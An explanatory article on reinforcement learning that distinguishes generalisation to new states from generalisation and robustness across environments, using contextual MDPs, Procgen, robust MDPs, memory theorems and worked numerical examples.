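# Generalisation and robustness in reinforcement learning: how they differ across environments, and what it takes to show each

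## What is a reinforcement learning agent trained on, and what is it tested on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward when its actions turn out well, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, recommendation systems and resource management.

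Most agents eventually meet situations that their training did not contain, and researchers usually discuss how they cope in terms of generalisation and robustness. Generalisation, in the statistical sense, is good average performance on new cases from the same source as the training cases. Robustness is performance above a stated level under every change in a stated set. Authors use neither word consistently, partly because it is unclear what counts as a "case" when the agent generates its own experience.

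### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. One play-through, called an episode, ends when the character dies, takes the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

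The *state* is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next, including the character's position and speed, the positions of the enemies, and the layout of the platforms. An *action* is a move the player can make. The *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* in CoinRun is a fixed positive amount for the coin and nothing for anything else. Together with a distribution over starting states, these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), which textbooks write as a tuple $M = (S, A, R, T, p)$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. An *environment* is one such MDP with all its parts fixed.

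A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state it gives a probability to each action. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Cobbe and colleagues set it to 0.999. A near-perfect CoinRun player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so during training the reward for the coin is discounted to about 95% of its full value after 50 steps and 61% after 500. Published scores usually omit the discount. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that Atari researchers train agents on one objective and score them on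 a slightly different one, often without saying so.

The agent need not have access to the state. In CoinRun it receives an *observation*, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. The agent needs to know the character's velocity to act well, but a still image does not show it, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the corner of the image to encode horizontal and vertical speed. They could also have given the agent several successive frames, or a network with memory. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, later dropped the squares, which made the game considerably harder. A problem in which the agent receives observations instead of states is called a partially observable MDP. Castro argues that the Atari games are also partially observable MDPs, although many papers treat the screen image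 as the state. The distinction matters when judging whether a situation is new to the agent, because a new background can produce an image the agent has never received even though the underlying state is one it has met before.

### The standard that supervised learning sets

Most people's idea of a fair test in machine learning comes from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the set-up compactly. There is one distribution $p(x, y)$ of inputs and labels. The training set is a number of independent draws from it, and the learning algorithm looks for a function $f$ with a low average loss $L$ (a measure of error) on those draws. The test set is a further batch of independent draws from the same distribution, which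 the algorithm never touches. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two average losses:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{test}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{train}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

A large gap means that the function fits peculiarities of the training examples that do not recur elsewhere.

The held-out test earns its authority from a piece of elementary statistics. Once $f$ is fixed, its average score on $n$ independent draws cannot stray far from its true average. If every score lies in an interval of width $c$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error is at most

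$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a network is tested on 10,000 photographs and each answer is scored right or wrong, its measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy at 95% confidence. We can rely on that figure without understanding how the network works.

A guarantee of generalisation within the training distribution does not extend beyond it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) distinguishes generalisation within the training distribution from generalisation outside it, and gives the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging device. A model may perform worse on the new scans, and testing it on held-out scans from the old device would not have revealed the problem.

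### Where reinforcement learning departs from the standard

A reinforcement learning agent learns from experience produced by its own policy, rather than from a dataset it is given. Early in training on CoinRun, an agent that keeps falling into the first chasm collects thousands of images of the left-hand end of the level and none of the right. As the policy improves, the character gets further and the data change. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed while the distribution of samples varies with the choice of policy, whereas in supervised learning the distribution of samples stays fixed while the loss varies with the choice of predictor.

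A reinforcement learning agent's training data depends on its own behaviour, which complicates testing. Successive data points are not independent, because each state depends on the one before; *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that a physical robot cannot jump between unrelated states. The amount of data can also depend on the agent's skill. In many Atari games a better player survives longer, so training every agent for the same number of episodes gives quick learners more experience, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. And there is no obvious way to set aside some of the episodes as a test set, because they came from a succession of earlier policies and the finished policy would have produced different ones.

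A researcher can still freeze the policy and run it for a new set of episodes. The formula above then holds again, with episodes in place of photographs. But what those episodes measure depends on the environment, and for a long time researchers ran them in the training environment.

There are good reasons to test some agents in the environment where they trained. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that, unlike in supervised learning, evaluation often runs concurrently with learning, because the agent's performance while it learns is itself of interest. The training environment is also the right place to test a controller that will only be used on the machine where it learned. The practice became a problem when researchers applied it to benchmarks from which they hoped to draw wider conclusions. The best known is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of some 60 Atari games.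 In its original form, each game always began in the same state and contained no randomness, so an agent could reach a high score by memorising a good sequence of button presses, as Machado and colleagues note. Researchers responded by adding random delays of up to 30 steps at the start of an episode, and later "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the previous move whatever the agent chooses. These measures make it harder to succeed by memorisation, but the agent is still tested on the game on which it trained.

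Atari researchers divided games into training games and test games to check the learning algorithm's settings. They tuned the settings on a few games, then checked that the same settings worked on others. For each test game, they trained a new agent and tested it on that same game, so the split was not a held-out test of an agent. Castro reports that even this precaution has become less common.

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) contrast the classic practice of training and testing an agent in the same environment with the use of separate test sets in supervised learning. They regard the classic practice as a poor match for real use. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argues that in many fields some difference between the training environment and the world is unavoidable, because agents must train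 in simulators built from existing data, and such simulators are only ever approximately correct.

### Contexts: a way to describe many environments at once

Testing an agent in a different environment requires a way to define that environment, usually the contextual MDP. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) proposed this framework with the example of a website whose visitors respond differently according to traits such as age, location and device. These traits do not change during a visit, and the site cannot see all of them. Hallak and colleagues called such a hidden, static parameter the *context*.

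In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, a contextual MDP has a set $C$ of contexts and a distribution $p(c)$ over them. Each episode starts with a context $c$ drawn from this distribution, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can change the transition rule, the reward, the starting states and the way states turn into observations, but the set of actions must stay the same. Each context thus selects one environment, $\mathcal{M}_c$, and the contextual MDP is the whole family of these environments.

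Many kinds of problem fit this framework. In CoinRun the context is the seed, a number the game uses to generate a particular level (though Bertoin and Rachelson, for instance, treat all the levels of a game as parts of a single MDP). *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses physical properties such as gravity and friction as contexts and keeps the reward the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest medical treatment as another example, where the patient is the context and treating a new patient means acting in a new environment. The agent may observe the context, observe part of it (such as a medical history), or have to infer it from what happens. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes the framework as the basis of most work on the subject.

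To test generalisation, the experimenter picks a training set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$, trains the agent only in environments from the first, and measures its expected return over the second. The test is *zero-shot* if the agent gets no further training in the test environments. The two sets may be drawn from one distribution, as in supervised learning, or come from different sources, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a factory. A good result on sets from one distribution is no evidence of how the agent will perform when the sources differ.

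### The Procgen protocol

Procgen, a suite of 16 games including CoinRun that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released in 2019, is a simple example of this arrangement. In each game, a generator uses a seed to create a level, including its layout, artwork and enemy positions. In the most common protocol, researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels of one game for 25 million time steps, then test it, with no further learning, on levels from the game's full distribution. In the terms above, $C_{\text{train}}$ is a set of 200 seeds and $C_{\text{test}}$ is the set of all seeds.

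The test set includes the training levels, but this hardly matters. The original CoinRun had $2^{32}$ seeds, so a random draw would land on one of 200 training levels about once in 21 million episodes.

Results are harder to compare when papers differ in their training levels or number of test episodes. The figure of 200 levels comes from Procgen's "easy" setting, which is meant for researchers with little computing power. Cobbe and colleagues used 500 levels and 200 million steps by default, on a harder distribution of levels. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains on the first 200 levels of each game, which it calls common practice. Consecutive seeds should be as varied as any others, but when different laboratories train on the same 200 levels, any quirk of those levels affects all their results alike. In the main CoinRun experiments of 2018, Cobbe and colleagues generated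 new training sets for each of five repetitions. They also averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes, which gives the margin of 1.4 percentage points worked out earlier for a game that is either won or lost. With 100 test episodes, the same formula guarantees a margin of only about 14 points.

### The generalisation gap and its weakness

The generalisation gap carries over from supervised learning with one change. Agents maximise return where classifiers minimise loss, so the order of subtraction flips:

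$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

Here $R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C'})$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when contexts come only from the set $C'$. The gap is the average return on the training environments minus the average return on the test environments. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) gives the form that suits Procgen, in which the first term is an average over a finite sample of environments and the second is an average over the whole distribution that the sample came from.

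The gap can be very misleading on its own. A policy that picks its moves at random does about equally badly on training and test levels, so its gap is close to zero. To find out what score is trivially achievable in each Procgen game, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, this policy averaged 5. It cannot tell a training level from a test level, so its gap should be about zero. A hypothetical agent that averages 9 on its training levels and 7 on new ones has a larger gap, 2, but plays new levels better. Some of the small gaps in Cobbe and colleagues' own Procgen results came from low scores on both training and test levels.

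The gap between training and test return can also be misleadingly small if the test environments happen to be easier than the training ones, or if a change to the algorithm lowers the training return without changing the test return.

Kirk and colleagues nevertheless see some use for the gap between training and test performance. Benchmark games are very different from the tasks for which people ultimately want these algorithms, so an algorithm whose performance drops little between training and test may be a safer choice for a new setting than one that scores higher but drops further. The gap is therefore worth checking when predictability matters more than the score, although the higher scorer is still the better agent on the test distribution. They recommend judging by test return first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate algorithms with nearly equal test returns.

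It also helps to give the test return a meaningful zero. Procgen's normalised score does so by subtracting the blind policy's result and dividing by the distance from there to the best achievable score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

On this scale the blind CoinRun policy gets 0, while the imaginary agent gets 0.8 on its training levels and 0.4 on new ones.

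## How does coping with a new state differ from coping with a new environment?

When an agent reaches an unfamiliar state in its training environment, the transition and reward rules are the same as in the states it already knows. In a new environment, either may differ, and the agent may be unable to tell. This changes which policies are good and what a policy must be able to do.

### Three objectives

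Bertoin and Rachelson distinguish three problems that are often called generalisation. In the formulas below, $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$.

In the single-environment problem, $M$ is fixed and the agent has visited only some of its states during training. The objective is the ordinary one,

$$\max_{\pi} J_M(\pi),$$

but the policy should act well in every state of $M$, including those the agent never visited. Bertoin and Rachelson regard this as the proper counterpart of generalisation in supervised learning.

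In the average problem, which they call domain generalisation, environments come from a distribution $p$, and the policy should have the highest mean return:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

In the worst-case problem there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of environments and no distribution over it. The policy should do as well as possible in whichever environment suits it least:

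$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi).$$

The worst-case problem is usually called a *robust MDP*, and $\mathcal{U}$ is its *uncertainty set*. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory for planners who must estimate transition probabilities from data. Suppose an engineer's records suggest that a worn machine has a 10% chance of failing in the next week, but are consistent with any figure from 5% to 15%. According to Iyengar, the common practice is to ignore the error and compute the best policy for the estimate. That policy may do badly if the true figure is 15%. The robust approach is to put every figure in the range into the uncertainty set, value each policy by its lowest expected return over the set, and choose the policy whose lowest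 return is highest.

The robust policy comes with a guarantee, which Grand-Clément (2026) sets as an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the uncertainty set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition rule, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its worst-case value or more. That value is the highest that any policy can guarantee over the whole set.

### Average against worst case

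The average and worst-case objectives can favour different policies. Take three equally likely environments and two policies with these returns:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Policy B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 |

Policy A scores higher on average, 7.0 to 6.67, but policy B scores higher in the worst case, 6 to 1. An operator who will run the agent thousands of times across all three environments and can tolerate some poor results should choose A, while one who will install it once, in an environment they cannot predict, may well prefer B.

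A's lead also depends on the probabilities. If environment 3 has probability $q$, policy A averages $10 - 9q$ and policy B averages $7 - q$, so B overtakes A once $q$ exceeds 3/8. An operator who can say only that $q$ lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.45 can compare the lowest averages over that range, which are 5.95 for A and 6.55 for B. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe this compromise as the distributionally robust MDP. Its uncertainty set $\mathcal{F}$ contains distributions over environments:

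$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains a single distribution, this is the average problem. If it contains every distribution over the set of environments, it is the worst-case problem, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst environment.

A policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its average return. Policy B returns at least 6 in each environment, so it averages at least 6 however likely each environment is. An average is only weak evidence about the worst case, because a policy that averages 7 over a hundred equally weighted environments could return 10 in seventy of them and zero in the other thirty.

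### Are these problems really unrelated to the single-environment one?

Bertoin and Rachelson argue that the average and worst-case problems are "unrelated and much harder" than generalisation within one MDP, but "unrelated" is too strong.

One connection appears when the agent can observe the context. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) treats the context as part of the state, which turns the family of environments into one large MDP. A policy's average return over the family is its return in the large MDP, so maximising the average is a single-environment problem with more states. In the example above, the operator had to choose between policies A and B only because the agent could not tell the environments apart. An agent that could recognise environment 3 would follow B there and A elsewhere, averaging 8.67 with a worst case of 6.

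The problems also come together when the environments are very similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, restate a classical result, the Simulation Lemma. Suppose that episodes last $H$ steps and that the total return always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$, and the probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$. Then for every policy $\pi$,

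$$\big|J_{M_1}(\pi) - J_{M_2}(\pi)\big| \le (\xi_r + \xi_{tr})\,H.$$

If the environments differ by 0.0001 at each of 100 steps, the returns differ by at most 0.02. A policy that is optimal in one of these environments is therefore within 0.04 of optimal in all the others, so it also nearly solves the average and worst-case problems.

So the claim needs narrowing to environments that differ substantially in ways the agent cannot observe. For those there is a real structural difference.

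### In one environment, the past does not matter

Grand-Clément gives the relevant theorem about single environments. If an MDP has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some policy takes one definite action in each state, ignores everything that happened earlier, and does at least as well as any other policy from every starting state. The reason lies in the Bellman equation. Writing $v(s)$ for the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$,

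$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big].$$

The right-hand side does not include the history that led to $s$, because neither the reward nor the next state depends on it. An action that is best in $s$ is therefore best however the agent got there.

When the agent meets a new state of the same environment, a correct action exists and depends only on that state. The agent may have to infer this action from what worked in other states, much as a classifier infers the label of a new photograph. One policy is optimal from every state, so the agent doesn't have to do worse in some states to do better in others. A small network may still have to make that tradeoff, because the theorem is about policies that are free to choose any action in any state. The theorem also requires the agent to observe the state. In CoinRun without the painted squares that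 show speed, for example, the agent can benefit from memory even within one level.

Robust MDPs do not always have this property. Grand-Clément constructs an example with two possible starting states and one unknown probability $p$ that affects both. In one state, the best action returns $1 - p$. In the other, the agent can take a safe return of 0 or a gamble with an expected return of $2p - 1$. If every episode begins in the gambling state, the agent should play safe, because the gamble has an expected return of $-1$ when $p = 0$. If episodes begin in either state with equal probability, the agent should gamble half the time. A low $p$ reduces the gamble's expected return but raises the return in the other state, so gambling half the time gives an average return of 0.25 whatever $p$ is. Always playing safe gives an average of 0 if $p = 1$. The best behaviour in the gambling state depends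 on where the episode might have begun, which cannot happen in an ordinary MDP.

### Two environments that look the same

A smaller example shows the role of memory on its own. An agent stands in a room with two identical doors. Behind one is a prize worth 1, and reaching it ends the episode. The other leads to an empty passage that returns the agent to the room two steps after its first choice. The prize is always behind the left door in one environment and always behind the right door in the other, and the room looks the same in both. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prize found on the second attempt is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

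| Policy | Prize on left | Prize on right | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flip a coin once and keep to that door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip a coin on every visit | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Go left, then switch after a failure | 1 | 0.81 | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| Flip a coin, then switch after a failure | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

A fixed choice of door solves either environment on its own, but across the two it averages 0.5 and has a worst case of 0. Choosing with a single coin flip gives the same average, but the expected return is 0.5 in both environments, so randomness alone raises the worst case to 0.5. An agent that flips again on each visit does better. Its expected return $x$ satisfies $x = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.81x$, which gives 0.84.

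An agent that always tries the same door first, and switches after a failure, gets 1 in one environment and 0.81 in the other. Its average of 0.905 is the highest possible, since no policy can average better than an even chance on the first attempt and certainty on the second. Its worst case is slightly below that of an agent that chooses at random and has no memory. An agent that chooses its first door at random and switches after a failure gets 0.905 in both environments, which is the best possible average and the best possible worst case.

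Memory helps more when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. In Grand-Clément's version, the agent returns to the choice whether or not it has succeeded, and gets a reward of 1 after each correct choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best memoryless policy guarantees a return of 2.37. A policy that flips a coin once and then acts on what it learned guarantees 4.29, close to the 4.74 an agent can get if it knows the environment from the start.

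This is consistent with the founding papers on robust MDPs, where memoryless policies suffice because the papers assume a property of the uncertainty set called *rectangularity*. In Iyengar's form, an imagined adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, and no choice restricts any later one. Iyengar proves that, under this assumption, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and time step is optimal for the worst case. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that the decision-maker then effectively gains nothing from taking past outcomes into account.

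The two-door set is not rectangular in this sense, because the prize is missing from one door exactly when it is behind the other. To make the set rectangular we would have to add an environment with no prize at all. Every policy would then have a worst case of 0, and memory would indeed be useless. Iyengar concedes that the assumption is "not always appropriate", and here it would protect the agent against a danger that does not exist. But it makes the calculation manageable. For the uncertainty sets that Iyengar studies, solving the robust problem takes only modestly more work than solving an ordinary MDP. For general sets, Grand-Clément shows that it can be NP-hard even to decide whether the worst-case return of one given policy falls below a given level. (Computer scientists know of no efficient method for any NP-hard problem.)

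### When an agent must have a memory

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) formalise the lesson of the two doors as a theorem. Their agent acts in one of several environments without being told which one. It condenses its history into a memory and chooses each action based on that memory and its current goal.

The theorem assumes that two environments share a state, the bottleneck, which every near-optimal policy reaches with probability at least $\rho$, at a step no later than $T$. It also assumes that no action is good there in both environments, and that a bad action costs at least $\Delta$ in return. Now take a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in both environments. If

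$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\Delta,$$

then the contents of the agent's memory at the bottleneck must have a different distribution in the two environments.

To see why, suppose the distributions were the same. The agent would then choose each action with the same probability in both environments. Since no action is good in both, it would choose badly at least half the time in one of them. With each bad choice, the agent loses at least $\Delta$, discounted by at most $T$ steps, and it reaches the bottleneck with probability at least $\rho$. It would therefore fall short by at least the amount on the right of the inequality.

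The two-door example meets the assumptions. The bottleneck is the starting room, so $\rho = 1$ and $T = 0$. Choosing the wrong door lowers the return by $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, so the threshold is 0.095. The agent has no history at the start, so its memory is the same in both environments. By the theorem, no policy can come closer than 0.095 to the optimum in both. The agent that flips a coin and then switches falls short by exactly 0.095 in each.

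Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world. The agent walks along a corridor to a fork and must reach either the upper or the lower end, as its goal directs. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" buttons have swapped functions, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. They trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
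| Recurrent network (memory of the whole episode) | 75–78% |
| Short window of recent states and actions | 88% |
| No memory, but told whether the buttons have swapped | 100% |

The memoryless agent's 19% success rate overstates the disadvantage of having no memory. A memoryless policy that always picks the same button for a given goal succeeds half the time, so 50% is a better baseline for measuring the benefit of memory. According to Yamin and colleagues, the agent did worse than this because the two versions of the world gave it conflicting training signals, and it often failed to choose a path at the fork before time ran out.

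To check what the agents' memories contained, they also trained a simple classifier to predict from an agent's internal activity whether the buttons had swapped. When any agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After agents with memory had entered an arm and come back, its accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%, while for the memoryless agent it stayed at 50%. The memory also held some detail about how the world worked. A second small network could use one recurrent agent's memory to predict where a move at the fork would lead with an error of 17%, against 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. These agents had to try a button and see the result before they could know what it did, so even a capable agent may start badly in a new environment.

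### Limited training can hide the environment too

In the examples so far, the observation omits something the agent needs. Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent with limited training can also lack information it needs, even when the observation omits nothing.

They demonstrate this with a guessing game built on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category. If the guess is correct, the episode ends. If it is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again at the same picture. The picture determines the right answer, so the game is a fully observed MDP, and the optimal policy is to guess the correct category on the first try.

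Ghosh and colleagues trained a picture-classifying agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the return from each action. When the agent misclassified a new picture, it repeated its wrong guess for the rest of the episode. The researchers compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that tried categories in order of confidence. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but both variants did better than the DQN agent on new ones.

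Suppose an agent keeps guessing what a picture shows until it is right, and its estimates of 90% for a coat and 10% for a shirt are accurate. If it always guesses "coat", then one time in ten it will be wrong forever. If it remembers its wrong answers and eliminates them, it makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory can't do this, so it has to randomise. If it guesses in proportion to its confidence, it averages 1.0 wrong guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless rule is to guess in proportion to the square root of the confidence. The agent then guesses "coat" three times in four and averages 0.6 wrong guesses.

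Their general account is that a limited training set is consistent with many different environments, here with many different ways of labelling the unseen pictures. The agent does not know which is real, so at test time it is effectively in a partially observable problem. They call this the *epistemic POMDP*, a POMDP being a partially observable MDP and "epistemic" referring to the agent's lack of knowledge. In each episode, nature draws an environment $M$ from the posterior distribution $P(M \mid D)$, the probabilities that remain reasonable after seeing the training data $D$, and does not reveal it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this imaginary problem equals its expected return at test time:

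$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

This is the average objective again, except that the distribution comes from the agent's own uncertainty. The proof assumes that the real environment is drawn from the prior distribution. If that prior is badly wrong, the best policy for the epistemic POMDP may not be the best in the real environment.

The result makes the distinction between new states and new environments less clear. A new picture in the guessing game is a new state of a single environment, but the agent still benefits from memory. The guessing game and the two-door room do differ in whether more training can reduce the agent's uncertainty. With enough labelled pictures, a memoryless policy would be right nearly every time, but in the two-door room no amount of training would reveal where the prize is in the next episode.

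Uncertainty can also make it sensible to choose a strategy that is worse in every known environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that feeds the otters in different zoos. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that always marks them correctly. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos correctly, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better unless the robot can correctly read more than 95% of unfamiliar maps.

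A maze-solving agent should move decisively in mazes like those it knows and explore at random only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that don't distinguish between these two cases can perform arbitrarily badly. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to the policy, as many algorithms do, is therefore not enough.

They also built an algorithm, LEEP, that approximates the epistemic POMDP. It trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels, penalises each for departing from a combined policy, and uses the combined policy at test time. On four Procgen games, with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher on the test levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. When they cut the number of Maze levels to 50, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy,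 while LEEP avoided the decline.

These results fit the theory but support it only indirectly, because combining several policies often helps for other reasons. Ghosh and colleagues checked this by training four policies without the penalty. Together, these also beat PPO in Maze, but by less than LEEP did. The combined policy has no memory, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would have gained in these games by updating its beliefs during an episode.

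### How hard is it to find a policy that works everywhere?

Some families of environments pose no such dilemma, because a single memoryless policy is optimal in all of them. Malik and colleagues prove that the average problem can be extremely hard even for these families.

In their construction, all the environments share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and the rewards at each step differ only by an amount of order $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Some policy earns the best possible return from the starting state in every environment. Each environment is also easy to solve on its own. The learner may sample as many environments as it likes at no cost, and may ask for the reward and next state of any action in any state, without having to play its way there. Even so, to get within 0.25 of the best average return with a probability of at least one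 half, any algorithm needs a number of questions of the order of

$$\min\{|A|^{H},\, 2^{d}\},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe each state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and enough features, that is about $10^{15}$ questions.

The environments in the construction share a branching tree of possible paths. They differ by only $1/H$ per step, but over $H$ steps these differences add up enough to hide the path that earns reward in every environment. A learner can quickly find a good path in any one environment, but this helps little in finding the common one. The $1/H$ threshold is sharp. When the differences are much smaller than $1/H$, the Simulation Lemma applies and solving one environment solves them all.

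Malik and colleagues also find that learning is feasible when a common policy is near-optimal from every state in every environment, not just from the starting state. Their algorithm builds a policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples environments, estimates the best return still obtainable after each action, and picks the action with the highest average. This can fail if the best continuation differs between environments, because the agent must follow the same one in all of them. The condition ensures that one continuation is near-optimal in every environment.

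The guarantee also requires that the environments share deterministic transitions and that the learner can efficiently estimate the best return from any state. Under these conditions the number of questions grows only polynomially, but it can still be large. For two actions, 50 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about two million sampled environments at each step.

These theorems largely support the "much harder" half of Bertoin and Rachelson's claim, at least in the worst case. In the hard family, the number of questions needed to solve each environment alone grows polynomially with the length of the episode, and only finding one policy for all of them takes exponentially many. Real families of environments may be easier. Malik and colleagues describe their positive result as several steps removed from practice, and suggest that it might apply where a known procedure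 translates different environments into common terms. For a car that drives in several countries, such a procedure would extract the meaning of each country's road signs. Engineers rarely have such a procedure and usually have to learn it from data, which by the same lower bound can also take exponentially many questions in the worst case.

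## Why are the two so often confused?

Much of the confusion starts with the word "environment". Whoever models a problem has some freedom to decide what counts as one MDP. A set of CoinRun levels can be treated as one environment with many starting states, or as many environments. An agent that does well on new levels has generalised across states if the levels form one environment, and across environments if each level is a separate one.

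### One environment or many?

Bertoin and Rachelson argue that an agent that learns to play every level of a game is solving a single MDP, because the rules for movement and reward are the same on all levels, which differ only in the part of the state space that the agent explores. These parts can overlap, for instance when two levels end in the same way. The best action in a given state is also the same on every level. A person would describe the game similarly, saying that jumping works the same way everywhere and that a new level rearranges familiar objects.

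*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) instead treats the variants of a game as a distribution over MDPs, from which the experimenter draws a finite training set. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does the same for Procgen, with one partially observable MDP for each seed.

The advantage of this description is that it shows how many independent draws the agent has learned from. An agent that trains on 200 Procgen levels for 25 million steps receives millions of images but only 200 levels, and images from the same level share its layout and artwork. Song and colleagues use a bound from Wang and colleagues' work on the generalisation gap. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

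$$\mathrm{Rad}_m + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of training levels and $\mathrm{Rad}_m$ measures how far the returns of the available policies can depend on which levels came up. More levels shrink the second term, but more steps on the same levels do not.

Bertoin and Rachelson consider the distinction unnecessary. They describe a single MDP in which the starting state and the way the screen is drawn are chosen at random, and the agent's performance is the average over these choices. They depart from this in the paper's introduction, where they describe training on some levels of a platform game as training on "a specific distribution of environments".

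Kirk and colleagues show formally that both descriptions are available. In their definition, a contextual MDP is itself one larger, partially observable MDP, in which each state is a pair $(s', c)$ of an ordinary state and a context. The rule that the context stays fixed during an episode becomes a condition on the transitions:

$$T\big((s'', c'') \mid (s', c), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c'' \neq c.$$

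The larger process is a single environment made up of disconnected parts, one for each context. Restricting it to one context gives the individual environment $\mathcal{M}_c$.

Merging the environments into one larger process does not make the agent's task easier. No action leads from one environment to another, so an agent could explore its training environments forever without reaching a state in a new one. Merging can also obscure a claim about worst-case performance, because the return in the larger process is an average over environments.

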